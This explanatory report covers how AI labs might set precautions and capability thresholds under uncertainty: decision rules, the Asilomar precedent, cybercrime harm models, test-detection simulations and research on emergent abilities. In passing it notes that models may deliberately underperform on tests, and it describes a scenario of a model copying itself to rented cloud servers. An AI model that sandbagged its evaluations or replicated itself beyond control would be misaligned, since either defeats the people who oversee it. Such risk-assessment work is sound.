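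Whether a lab can do without a probability depends on the knowledge condition. Manson used the catastrophe principle to show that if a bare possibility of catastrophe is enough to meet this condition, the principle can also count against a precaution, because the precaution might itself lead to catastrophe. For example, a cancelled model might have helped someone stop a plague. This objection resembles a standard reply to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because unbelief might bring eternal punishment. The reply is that, for all anyone knows, God might punish people who believe only to protect themselves.

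The obvious fix is to require some evidence, but then people have to decide how much, which Turner and Hartzell call the threshold problem. A very low standard lets in almost any fear, while a very high one makes the principle useless in the uncertain cases it was invented for. Even Sunstein, who describes the strong version in order to criticise it, requires some minimum scientific plausibility so that it isn't absurd.

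The ethicist David Resnik tries to avoid numbers by asking whether a threat is plausible rather than how probable it is. A threat is plausible if scientific arguments support it, such as a precedent or a close analogy, even if it will almost certainly never happen. Another philosopher, Simon Caney, argues that people should treat a plausible violation of human rights as if it were certain, provided they can avoid it without violating other rights. On these views, once a threat is plausible, raising its estimated probability from 1 to 20 percent would make no difference.

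A lab would still have to decide which scenarios are too far-fetched to pass the plausibility test. Someone who thought the chance of a jump was one in a billion would hardly spend $50 million just because the scenario was coherent. In practice, the test acts much like a minimum probability, although it is vaguer. Most precautionary principles therefore make the probability less important but still relevant.

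An explicit minimum can also be hard to apply. McClelland (2026), in *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness*, considers a precautionary rule under which people protect an AI system's welfare if it is likely enough to be sentient. Nobody can apply that rule with confidence if the margin of error for this probability extends to both sides of the threshold. At the imaginary lab, a threshold of 5 percent would leave the staff undecided, because it lies between their two estimates.

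### Looking only at the worst case

Some philosophers would set the probabilities aside and use the maximin rule, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. This can be far too cautious. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which one option yields 7 or 6 and another yields 15 or 5, depending on circumstances. Someone using maximin takes the first option because its minimum is higher, and so gives up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1.

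In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed limiting maximin to decisions that meet four conditions, which draw on the work of John Rawls:

- The decision makers can't know the probabilities, or have only very insecure estimates.
- They care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable possible outcomes.
- The outcomes under consideration are realistic.

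Gardiner uses buying insurance as an everyday example. The imaginary lab might meet three of the conditions: its staff can't settle on a probability, a stolen model could contribute to mass deaths, and experts can describe how. But its investors care a great deal about the gains from a better model. The public, which would bear most of the harm, might care much less about having that model a month earlier.

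Maximin also works badly with imperfect safeguards. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson imagines a dying lake that people could treat with iron acetate. The treatment might save the lake, fail, or prove unnecessary because the lake will recover anyway. It would also harm land animals that drink the water. If the lake's death counts as −12 and the harm to the animals as −5, the worst result of treating the lake is −17, because the treatment could fail and still harm the animals. The worst result of leaving the lake alone is −12. Maximin therefore favours leaving it alone, which Hansson accepts as the cautious choice.

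The lab's security programme has the same drawback. If a skilled thief might still get through and cause the full loss, the worst outcome of buying the programme is the full loss plus $50 million. A lab following strict maximin would therefore reject it, along with almost every real security measure. Maximin is better suited to deciding whether to train the model at all, because cancelling the run guarantees that nobody can steal the model.

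Minimax regret gives a different answer. Regret is the gap between the result people get and the best result they could have had in the same circumstances. Leaving the lake alone risks a regret of 7, if the treatment would have worked, while treating it risks at most 5, so someone using this rule would treat the lake. Advocates of precaution have defended both rules, but Steel objects that a principle can't give useful guidance if it is identical to two rules that contradict each other.

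Steel also thinks Gardiner's conditions pick out decisions that are already easy. If a cheap measure is certain to prevent a catastrophe, nearly every decision rule favours it, so such cases don't show which rule to follow when the measure is expensive or might fail. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) goes further, using examples from navigation to argue that precautions have no common core and no single scale of strength.

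### Can every option be forbidden?

Sunstein mainly objects that a strong precautionary principle forbids every option, including doing nothing. A regulator who insists on long drug trials protects patients from unsafe medicines but keeps useful ones from people who need them. A country that bans nuclear power will probably burn more coal. Sunstein suggests that people overlook this because they keep only some of the dangers "on screen".

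Even spending money can be dangerous, because people with less money tend to be less healthy. Sunstein cites disputed estimates that one person dies for every $7 million to $50 million that regulation costs. At that rate, the lab's $50 million programme could cause between one and seven deaths. Suppose a jump would kill 1,000 people if the lab had no safeguard, and the programme would halve the toll. If the chance of a jump is 1 percent, the programme saves five lives on average and may do more harm than good. At 20 percent it saves 100, so the lab needs an estimate of the probability to answer Sunstein's objection.

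Defenders reply that most versions of the principle apply only to severe dangers, so minor side effects don't count. Steel thinks that requiring a fixed minimum of evidence is an inadequate reply, because the evidence that a precaution causes harm may meet that minimum too. Steel also rejects the suggestion to consider only the danger that prompted the precaution. For example, a doctor who prescribes antibiotics before surgery to prevent infection still has to consider that heavy use breeds resistant bacteria.

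Steel's solution is to make the precaution proportionate to the threat, using two tests. The consistency test requires that the version of the principle used to justify a precaution does not also count against it. The efficiency test selects the least costly precaution that passes the consistency test. To find a suitable version, people choose a safety target and define harm as missing it. They then look for the least demanding knowledge condition that gives consistent advice.

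The lab might begin with the rule "take no step that could possibly lead to a catastrophe". This fails the consistency test because it forbids both the training run and a delay, which could let a less careful rival take the lead. Next the lab could try "take no step for which there is good evidence of a route to catastrophe". If there is good evidence that thieves want the weights and could get them, but only speculation about the rival, this rule forbids training with weak security and permits the delay. Efficiency then favours any less burdensome plan that meets the same safety target, such as starting the security work early enough that it doesn't delay the run.

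If the evidence about the rival is just as good, the lab has to raise the standard of evidence or find another precaution. So the answer to Sunstein works when one danger is much better supported than the other. The lab has to compare how believable the two dangers are, but it doesn't need precise probabilities to do that.

### Choosing with a range of probabilities

People who distrust a single probability may still be willing to give a range. Suppose the imaginary lab commissions outside forecasters, who will say only that the chance of a jump lies somewhere between 0.001 and 5 percent. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), in *Maxmin expected utility*, developed a rule for decisions of this kind. For each option, the lab calculates the expected value under every probability in the range and keeps the lowest result. It then chooses the option whose lowest result is highest. In symbols, it prefers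 option f to option g if

min E_p[u(f)] > min E_p[u(g)]

where u is the value of an outcome, E_p is the average value when the probability is p, and each minimum covers every p in the range. Maximin compares the worst outcomes, while maxmin expected utility compares averages under the worst believable probability.

The security programme costs $50 million and halves a $10 billion loss, which gives these total expected costs:

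| Option | If p is 0.001% | If p is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| No security programme | $0.1 million | $500 million |
| Security programme | $50.05 million | $300 million |

The highest expected cost is $500 million without the programme and $300 million with it, so the lab should buy the programme. The programme's cost still matters under this rule. If a jump would cause a loss of only $500 million, the highest expected cost would be $25 million without the programme and $62.5 million with it, so the lab should not buy it.

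*Objective and Subjective Rationality* contrasts the maxmin rule with a stricter test, under which one option beats another only if it does at least as well under every probability in the range. Neither of the lab's options passes, because the programme costs far more than it saves if the probability is 0.001 percent, and going without it costs more if the probability is 5 percent. The stricter test therefore gives no answer, which accurately reflects the evidence, but the lab still has to decide.

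Under the maxmin rule, this decision depends only on the top of the forecasters' probability range. The break-even probability is 1 percent, so the lab buys the programme if the upper limit is 5 percent and refuses it if the limit is 0.9 percent. The staff could stop arguing about the most likely figure, but they would probably start arguing about the highest figure a reasonable person could hold.

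*Weighing the Risks of Climate Change* (Buchak, 2019) offers an alternative that counts bad outcomes more heavily without ignoring good ones. In one example, a cautious person weights the better of two outcomes by the square of its probability and gives the remaining weight to the worse one. If a jump has a 0.5 percent chance, the better outcome has a probability of 99.5 percent and a weight of about 99 percent, so the jump counts as if its chance were about 1 percent. For the lab's $10 billion loss, this weighting halves the break-even probability to roughly 0.5 percent.

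Buchak argues that when we choose for others whose attitudes to risk we don't know, we should be as cautious as a reasonable person could be. The argument concerns future generations and the climate, but it also fits a lab whose mistakes would mostly hurt outsiders. It doesn't help a lab that has no probability it trusts, because the method requires one.

### What a delay could cost

The maxmin example so far counts a month's delay as part of the $50 million, but someone worried about rivals would say the delay is also dangerous. Suppose it adds a probability q that a competitor with poor security produces the dangerous model and causes a separate $10 billion loss. At the pessimistic end of the forecasters' range, the programme saves the lab $200 million in expected cost. The delay cancels that saving if q reaches 2 percent. If the lab can't rule out a q of 4 percent, the maxmin rule favours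 training on schedule without the programme. The rule favours the option with the lowest worst-case expected cost, which isn't always the option people call cautious.

History offers some evidence about whether acting too late or taking excessive precautions is the more common mistake. Steel studied cases of late action and cases that critics had called excessive precaution. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Steel found that slow responses had often led to serious and lasting harm. In the supposedly excessive cases, governments had often not regulated at all or had taken mild, easily reversed measures, such as a warning label on American products containing saccharin.

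Steel explains the pattern by arguing that delay is more likely when an influential group gains now and the harm is uncertain or far away. AI labs fit that description well. But the cases of late action come from a collection about ignored warnings, which is not a fair sample of all regulation. They also don't settle the question of drug trials, where people who die waiting for a medicine are much harder to identify than people killed by a bad one.

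The objection to delay is much stronger against some safeguards than others. Postponing a model that would help doctors or defend computer networks deprives its users of that help. Training staff to respond to a theft, or improving security while the previous model is still in use, need not delay a release.

### Containment at Asilomar

Biologists faced a similar choice in the 1970s, when they learned to join DNA from different organisms. The biochemist Paul Berg had planned to take DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents and insert it into a bacterium related to ones that live in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the altered bacteria might escape and spread cancer. In 1974 Berg and other leading researchers asked scientists everywhere to hold off on the most worrying experiments. About 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975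 to decide how to resume the work.

Nobody at Asilomar could calculate the probability of an epidemic. The organisers' summary statement sorted experiments by estimated risk, from minimal to high, and matched the containment to the risk. Minimal-risk work needed only ordinary laboratory hygiene, while high-risk work required an isolated facility with airlocks. The organisers placed DNA from warm-blooded animals in a higher tier than DNA from cold-blooded ones because it was more likely to contain hidden viruses that could infect people. They judged some experiments too dangerous to do with the containment then available. The scientists used judgements of likelihood only to rank experiments.

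The plan also relied on weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory. These took more than a year to develop, and researchers had to wait for them before doing certain experiments. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the recommendations into detailed rules, with four levels of physical containment.

Scientists then tested their fears and found, in one set of experiments, that bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse virus were far less able to infect mice than the virus itself. The NIH began relaxing its rules at the end of the decade, and by the early 1980s most of this work needed only basic precautions. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economist Alan Randall argues that a good precaution should both protect people and produce evidence about the threat. Containment did both, because it let researchers study the hazard while limiting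 the damage if they were wrong.

Asilomar is a good precedent for starting with strict safeguards and loosening them later, but a weaker one for expecting the danger to shrink. The biologists kept testing the same few kinds of bacteria, so their evidence accumulated, whereas an AI lab that finds one model harmless learns less about the next, larger one. The biologists also weakened their bacteria so that they wouldn't survive outside the laboratory, but AI labs can't yet build a model that stops working once it is stolen.

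### Preparing to respond to many threats

Governments usually prepare for threats by predicting them, ranking them by likelihood and impact, and planning for those at the top. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how this can fail. An influenza pandemic topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the plans did not anticipate a disease that people without symptoms could spread, as happened with Covid-19. Britain's national security assessment also leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or have an estimated likelihood below one in 100,000 years. A sudden jump in AI capability could easily fall outside those limits.

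Mengesha and colleagues propose planning around what a government can do, which they call its "capabilities" (as distinct from the capabilities of an AI model). One of their example scenarios is an unreleased model that copies itself to rented cloud computers. Even if officials don't know how likely this is, they can ask who would notice it, which agency would take charge and whether anyone has the legal power to shut the computers down.

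The method starts with a varied set of scenarios in four areas: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. In each area, the researchers choose three yes-or-no features, such as whether somebody intends the harm, and look for a scenario for each of the eight combinations. They then judge whether each government ability would help, whether officials could improvise it in time, and whether anything could replace it. They also rate its effectiveness and side effects.

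In a pilot, the team rated 13 of 65 abilities. The abilities to mobilise government institutions and to act jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the decision rules they tried. The order changed when they counted only abilities that could decisively stop a crisis. Mobilising institutions then qualified in 4 percent of scenarios, and containing a deployed model in 32 percent. The team judged that officials could not reliably improvise 12 of the 13 abilities. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 at once, so a government that lacked any one of those might fail.

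Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that these rankings are only an illustration, because they did the rating themselves, with at most two people rating each ability. Leaving out probabilities also gives every scenario equal weight, so the choice of scenarios affects the result. Twelve of the 15 scenarios that the United States once used for national emergency planning involved terrorism, which skewed the list of abilities towards that threat.

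An AI lab could borrow the idea on a smaller scale. Whether a dangerous jump involves biology or hacking, the lab will need someone with the authority to stop a training run at night, a quick way to cut off access to the model, and a government contact it can reach. These are cheap enough that even the staff who say 1 percent might support them. Expensive protection against theft is harder to justify this way, since a lab with a limited budget has to compare it with other uses of the money. The method also doesn't specify when a government should use the abilities it has built, so a lab that adopted it would still need a threshold for stopping the run.

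## Risk models and simulations for placing thresholds

Suppose the imaginary lab decides that its next model must not add more than $1 billion a year to the damage from cybercrime. Its testers can count how many simulated break-ins the model completes, but they need a risk model to estimate the damage in dollars from that count. A risk model breaks the path from an AI system's ability to real harm into steps and assigns a number to each.

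### From a limit on risk to a test score

Koessler and colleagues would use a risk model to turn a limit on risk into a capability threshold. The threshold is the level of ability at which the estimated risk would exceed the limit without extra safeguards.

Many other industries apply a risk limit directly, by estimating the risk of an activity and adding safety measures until the estimate falls below the limit. Koessler and colleagues would not rely on this method for AI yet, because the estimates are too unreliable. There are few past incidents to learn from, and the necessary information is split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about would-be attackers. A company that wants to release a model also has a reason to produce a low estimate, and the uncertainty makes a low estimate easy to defend. Capability tests have their own faults,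 but their results are much less uncertain than estimates of harm.

Even when setting thresholds, they want risk estimates to be weighed alongside expert judgement and engineering principles such as backup protections. A high estimate could also have a limited direct effect on a release, such as requiring the developer to inform the board or run more tests.

Rough estimates are still useful because they measure different risks in a common unit. Without one, a lab's separate thresholds for hacking and biology may allow very different amounts of harm, and nobody would notice. Choosing a limit in advance also makes it harder for the lab to decide, once it has a finished model, that whatever risk it found is acceptable.

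Risk limits in other industries vary too widely to offer an obvious one to copy. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the accepted annual probability ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion. Some regulators set disproportionately strict limits for large disasters. The Dutch nuclear limit, for example, becomes 100 times stricter when deaths rise tenfold.

### Turning expert judgement into a curve

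Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, explain how to build a risk model. They choose a scenario, such as a criminal group attacking a hospital, and break it into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that each stage succeeds and the resulting damage. They first estimate these numbers for attackers without AI, using past incidents where possible. Then they choose a relevant benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) and ask experts how the numbers would change as AI models solved harder tasks.

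A typical question for the experts is how likely a criminal group would be to develop a certain kind of malware if a given task were the hardest its AI model could solve more than nine times in ten. The experts answer alone, discuss their answers and then revise them. Repeating the question for about five tasks of increasing difficulty gives a curve that relates test scores to probabilities. A computer then draws repeatedly from the experts' ranges to produce a range of possible damage. A lab can work backwards from its limit on damage to the matching test score.

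To check their review process, Murray and colleagues secretly falsified three of twelve probabilities before sending them to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. This shows that the reviewer was paying attention, but one person's objections to three false numbers don't establish that the other nine were right. Experts are also scarce. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies the method to cyberattacks, but uses a human panel for only one scenario and experimental estimates from language models to cover more scenarios.

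### A worked example from cybercrime

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, wanted a minimum threshold that outsiders could check at any company. For each type of attack, they calculate:

expected harm = attempts per year × probability of success × harm per success

For each type of attack, they subtract the harm that would happen without AI. They then add up the differences and multiply the total by a number that represents how widely the developer releases the model.

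They start with an estimate that cybercrime without AI costs the world $500 billion a year, which they divide among ten types of attack. Phishing for passwords, for example, accounts for 80 million attempts, of which 10 percent succeed and cost $10,000 each, or $80 billion in all. They then suppose that anyone can use a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview through an online service. In this scenario, attackers make 20 percent more phishing attempts, and 12 percent of the extra attempts succeed. The cost of phishing rises from $80 billion to $99.2 billion, so the added harm is $19.2 billion.

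| Type of attack | Attempts without AI | Extra attempts | Success rate of extra attempts | Harm per success | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing for passwords | 80 million | 20% | 12% | $10,000 | $19.2 billion |
| Business email fraud | 2 million | 15% | 20% | $250,000 | $15 billion |
| Ransomware against larger companies | 50,000 | 10% | 60% | $4 million | $12 billion |
| Disruption of critical infrastructure | 60 | 2% | 0.2% | $3 billion | $7 million |
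| All ten types | | | | | $67.9 billion |

This calculation leaves out any improvement AI makes to the attempts criminals would have made anyway. If AI raised the success rate of all phishing from 10 to 12 percent, phishing alone would add $35.2 billion. Anterola and colleagues also leave out the use of AI for defence. If defenders used it to cancel three-quarters of the added harm from low-skill attacks, the total would fall to $30.7 billion.

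The release multiplier is 1 for public access through an online service. It is 2 for open weights, because anyone can copy the model and remove its protections. For vetted customers it ranges from 0.001 for the least skilled attackers, who would rarely pass the checks, to 0.09 for governments, which can pose as legitimate users.

| Who can use the model | Multiplier | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|
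| Anyone, with open weights | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Anyone, through an online service | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| Anyone, with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted customers | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| The developer's own staff | Nearly 0 | Under $0.01 billion |

To stay below $1 billion, the developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5 percent of the public level ($1 billion divided by $67.9 billion). The $1 billion figure comes from a California law on frontier AI, which applies it to a single incident. Most of the calculated harm comes from a huge number of small crimes, so Anterola and colleagues treat the figure only as a rough yardstick.

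The near-zero figure for internal use depends on theft being very unlikely. If stolen weights spread as widely as open ones, about a 0.7 percent yearly chance of theft would bring the expected harm to $1 billion.

### Measurements and assumptions

Only two important inputs come from outside evidence. Researchers estimated the $500 billion total from surveys of victims and from spending on security, with a 90 percent confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. The 60 percent success rate for ransomware against larger companies comes from a UK AI Security Institute test in which Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps of an attack on a simulated company network in 6 of 10 attempts.

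A simulated network is only a stand-in for a real company. Anterola and colleagues also calculated a success rate by multiplying estimates for each stage of an attack, most of them borrowed from a ransomware scenario. This gave 8.4 percent, about a seventh of the test result, and they did not resolve the discrepancy.

The other inputs are the authors' own assumptions, including the number of extra attempts, the success rates for low-skill attacks and every release multiplier. They also chose the figures for the ten types of attack to make the harm without AI add up to $500 billion, so the large share for phishing is an assumption too. Their only firm claim is that public access to a model like Mythos Preview would add more than $1 billion a year. With the lowest baseline of $100 billion, the added harm would still be $13.6 billion. The claim would fail only if the assumptions about AI's effect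 were far too high, but nobody has measured that effect.

The dollar figures can't place a capability threshold on this test, though, because the harm exceeds the $1 billion limit at every score. A model that failed all ten attempts would still add $49.9 billion, about fifty times the limit, because the assumed harm from low-skill attacks doesn't depend on the test. Going from no completed attacks to six adds another $18 billion.

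Anterola and colleagues therefore justify their threshold in another way. No model had completed the whole simulated attack before 2026, so they treat the first completion as a real change in ability. Their rule requires the lower end of the confidence interval for the completion rate to be above zero. With the type of interval they use, one success is enough, so the number of attempts matters a great deal. A model that succeeds 5 percent of the time has about a 60 percent chance of failing ten attempts in a row, but only an 8 percent chance of failing fifty. The computing allowance, which the rule fixes at 100 million tokens, also matters because models complete more steps when they can work for longer.

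Partial progress can give some warning before the first success. Claude Opus 4.5 completed an average of 11 of the 32 steps, Opus 4.6 completed 16, and Mythos Preview completed 22. Counting only full attacks would have shown no successes for either Opus model, then six in ten attempts for Mythos Preview. But OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also averaged 22 steps and completed the attack in only two of its ten attempts, so the average doesn't show exactly how close a model is to completing the full attack.

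### Why biology has no number

Anterola and colleagues tried the same method on biological weapons and found no defensible threshold. Researchers can check estimates about cybercrime against breach reports and other records. But there have been effectively no attempts at sophisticated biological attacks, so nobody has observed a success rate for the whole process, and the number of casualties is hypothetical. Experts can still give estimates, but nobody can check them against real attacks.

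Test results don't fill the gap, because no established test covers the whole path from plan to attack. Leading models do very well on questions about planning and score about 52 percent on a test of practical virology knowledge, compared with 22 percent for experts. The closest substitute for a full test is a set of Anthropic trials that measured how much its models improved people's written protocols. People scored 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5, just below the doubling Anthropic had chosen as a warning sign. Opus 4.6 then seemed slightly less helpful. The trials were small and had no published confidence intervals, so these differences may be noise.

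A small absolute increase in an attacker's chance of success could also meet a threshold that required only a doubling. Suppose an attacker's planning succeeds half the time, and the remaining stages together succeed once in 1,000 tries. Perfect help with planning would double the overall chance of success, but only from one in 2,000 to one in 1,000. Anterola and colleagues would therefore also require the improvement to come mainly from the difficult practical stages, such as obtaining materials, but nobody has suitable estimates for those stages. They also warn that laboratory automation is making the practical stages easier, so a lab can't count on them to remain a barrier.

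### Simulating a late warning

A threshold is of little use if the tests fail to detect when a model crosses it. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) simulated this problem with a single scale of danger from 0 to 10 and a threshold at 5. AI models move up the scale by one unit per step. The tests can miss a dangerous ability but never raise a false alarm, and the evaluators' estimate is the highest level of danger that any test has detected.

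Each part of the scale between the threshold and the model's true level gives the tests another chance to detect the crossing. If the tests are equally sensitive throughout, the chance that they all miss it is:

P(miss) = e^(−r(y − y*))

Here y is the model's true level of danger, y* is the threshold, and r is the sensitivity of the tests per unit of the scale. The results below are for r = 2 (strong tests), r = 0.5 (weak tests) and r = 0.1 (sparse testing).

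| Tests | Chance of missing the crossing by level 10 | Average delay if detected |
|---|---|---|
| Strong throughout | Almost 0 | 0.5 steps |
| Weak throughout | 8% | 1.5 steps |
| Strong up to level 6, then sparse | About 10% | Just under 0.5 steps |
| Weak up to level 6, then sparse | About 40% | 1.27 steps |

The averages leave out crossings that the tests never detect, so the delay in the last row looks shorter than the delay for weak tests throughout. These numbers only illustrate how the simulation behaves, since Bova and colleagues did not estimate them from real tests.

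Warnings come late when evaluators have too few tests for abilities just above the threshold. If the threshold lies in a sparsely tested range, the chance of missing the crossing exceeds 80 percent. Putting nearly all the tests well above the threshold also delays detection, by about one step, because evaluators lose track of progress on the way there. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing the budget between tests near the current level of ability and tests for more severe dangers.

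Competition can make the problem harder to see. In one simulation, developers invest heavily in tests at first, then cut back as the rewards for releasing better models grow. The early tests keep the estimates accurate for a while, but the accuracy collapses just past the threshold. Evaluators could easily mistake the early accuracy for evidence that they understand the danger.

In the formula, a larger jump between two rounds of testing is easier to detect. If a model moves from level 5 to level 6, weak tests have a 39 percent chance of detecting the crossing. If it jumps to level 9 instead, the same tests have an 86 percent chance, because the model has many more dangerous abilities for them to find. That chance falls to 55 percent if testing is sparse above level 6. Running the same tests again doesn't help in the simulation, which treats repeated results as identical.

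A large jump can therefore be easier to detect than a small step, but the lab gets no warning, so any safeguard that takes a long time to prepare will still be late. Bova and colleagues add that evaluators who see only a few widely spaced models learn less about how danger grows with general ability, so their next estimate can be badly wrong.

Real tests don't meet several of the simulation's assumptions. They can raise false alarms, and models may deliberately do badly on them. Bova and colleagues looked at evaluations by METR and Apollo Research but could not determine how sensitive either set was. The simulation is better at showing gaps in a testing programme than at predicting how long a warning will take.

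### Planning for a jump at an unknown time

The harm calculation and the simulation both start from a given level of ability and work out what follows, so neither predicts when a jump will happen. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, report on a workshop of 22 experts and conclude that the field has not agreed on a best method. They warn that rapid improvements in AI can suddenly change the risk. Checking a risk model against the past is difficult because reports of damage vary widely and attackers increasingly use AI, which makes it harder to know what would have happened without it.

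One alternative is a Bayesian network, a diagram of uncertain factors and the probabilities that connect them. Researchers can update it after a surprising test result. But the number of probabilities they must supply can grow exponentially as they add factors. A standard network also can't represent feedback, such as attackers and defenders adapting to each other. Jackson and colleagues add that experts struggle to estimate the probabilities reliably when there is little historical data.

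Anterola and colleagues suggest a way to recognise a jump in general ability. For models that might speed up AI research, their threshold is progress five times as fast as the earlier trend for at least three months. On Anthropic's combined index of benchmark scores, progress from Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview was about 2.7 times as fast as the earlier trend, well below the threshold. A developer can make this comparison only after it has the new model.

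The imaginary lab can still calculate in advance what a jump would cost. In the cybercrime example, going from no completed attacks to six adds $18 billion a year if the public can use the model. A $50 million safeguard that prevented half of that harm for one year would be worth buying if the chance of the jump were above about 0.6 percent. This break-even probability rises to 2.8 percent if the harm from cybercrime is at the low end of its range and falls to 0.3 percent if it is at the high end. The staff who put the chance of a jump at 20 percent would buy the safeguard in every case. Those who say 1 percent would buy it on the central estimate but not on the lowest one, so a better estimate of the harm could change their decision even without new evidence about when the jump will come.

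## Experiments on whether capability jumps can be predicted

The imaginary lab can estimate the consequences of a jump, but it also needs to know how likely one is. Developers can already forecast a model's pretraining loss quite well. This loss measures how badly the model predicts text before the later stages of training. To forecast it, developers train a series of small models, fit a curve called a scaling law to their losses, and extend the curve to a larger model. But developers can't tell from a low loss whether a model can break into a company's network, and since 2022 researchers have disagreed about whether specific abilities are as predictable as loss.

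### Abilities that smaller models lack

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability "emergent" if larger models have it but smaller ones don't, so that it couldn't have been predicted by extrapolating the smaller models' results. The paper collects dozens of examples from published tests. On one arithmetic test, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training used about 2 × 10²² calculations, then improved sharply. Google's LaMDA models needed about 10²³ to reach that point. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models trained with about 10²² calculations did no better than guessing, while models trained with 30 to 50 times as many did much better.

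Experts could also misjudge why a model fails a test. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance at judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suggested that the design or training method might be at fault. Google's PaLM later did better than chance with a similar design and about eight times as much training computation.

These comparisons often involved only a few model sizes. The PaLM model that succeeded had 540 billion parameters, and the next smaller version had 62 billion. A steady rise between those sizes would have looked like a jump. Wei and colleagues also warned that the scale at which an ability appears isn't fixed, because better training data can produce it in a smaller model.

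### How a score can create a jump

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that models improve smoothly and that researchers create apparent jumps by giving no credit for partly correct answers. If a model gets each part of an n-part answer right with probability p, the chance of a completely correct answer is roughly pⁿ. This assumes that errors are independent, which is not quite true in practice.

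Suppose a task has 20 steps and the model must get all of them right:

| Chance of success at each step | Average number of correct steps | Chance of completing the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 16 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 18 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 19 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 19.8 | 82% |

As the number of correct steps climbs slowly from 16 to 19.8 out of 20, the model goes from almost never completing the task to completing it reliably. A small test exaggerates the jump in completed tasks, because 50 attempts at 0.80 accuracy per step may well include no complete success.

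Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the jump turned into a smooth improvement. When they kept the strict score but used many more test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. They also examined BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, and found that more than 92 percent of the abilities others had labelled emergent appeared under one of two all-or-nothing scores. They also produced new "jumps" in image-processing networks by choosing a strict score.

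In an article by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), Schaeffer suggested that people could perhaps stop worrying about unpredictable abilities. But this does little to reassure a planner who cares about whole tasks, because an attacker can do much more damage with a model that completes a break-in than with one that fails at the last step, although a skilled attacker might finish the job by hand. When whole tasks matter, the strict score is the right measure, and the rise from 12 to 82 percent is real.

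A smooth score could still help if the lab could forecast it precisely. Suppose the lab predicts that its next model will succeed at each step with probability 0.97, which gives it a 54 percent chance of completing a 20-step task. If that forecast is off by 0.02, the true chance could be as low as 36 percent or as high as 82 percent. The lab also has to know which steps the task requires and whether the model can recover from its own mistakes. Wei and colleagues had already found that loss on six emergent BIG-Bench tasks improved while the models' scores stayed flat, but they couldn't predict from this when the scores would start to rise.

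### Jumps that remain under smoother scores

Some jumps remain when researchers change the scoring method. For *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models, with up to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They compared the models by pretraining loss instead of size. On eight of twelve tests, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, which covered exams and mathematics problems, models did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve.

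Du and colleagues found the same threshold when they measured the probability a model gave to the correct exam answer, which is a continuous score. The Brier score, a continuous measure of prediction error favoured by Schaeffer and colleagues, improved even before the threshold. But Du and colleagues point out that it can improve without the model getting better at the task.

If a lab knew the loss threshold for a dangerous ability, it could use its loss forecast to estimate when the ability would appear. But the threshold of 2.2 applies only to models with the same training text, method of dividing text into tokens, and design. Researchers found it by studying models on both sides of the threshold, which a lab can't do for an ability that no model has shown yet.

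Chance also affects whether a model gains a capability. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models hundreds of times, changing only the random seed, which sets a model's starting weights and the order of its training examples. The models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, the runs split into one group that did well and another that mostly failed. The share of successful runs rose gradually with model size, even though a series with only one run at each size could show a sudden leap.

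If 10 percent of training runs succeed at one model size and 30 percent succeed at the next size up, a lab that trains one model of each size has a 27 percent chance of seeing the smaller model fail and the larger one succeed. The lab could easily mistake this result for a threshold between the two sizes. In that case, a forecast for a single training run would have to include a probability of success as well as an expected score.

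Zhao and colleagues found a similar split in a real language model with half a billion parameters. They reset some of its final parts 80 times and retrained it each time on text that was 10 percent exam questions. Some copies scored near zero because they failed to answer in the required format, while others matched or beat random guessing. The split remained when the researchers measured loss instead of accuracy. A model three times as large learned the format every time. Larger models may therefore be more consistent at skills that small models only sometimes learn, but nobody has trained a frontier model 80 times to see how much its most advanced skills vary.

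### Fast changes within a training run

Abilities can also appear quickly during a single training run. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied Pythia, a set of small language models with many saved checkpoints. They used five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds for each. In one test, the model had to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned to do this, while some smaller ones never did. Larger models also learned earlier on average, but the timing varied from seed to seed.

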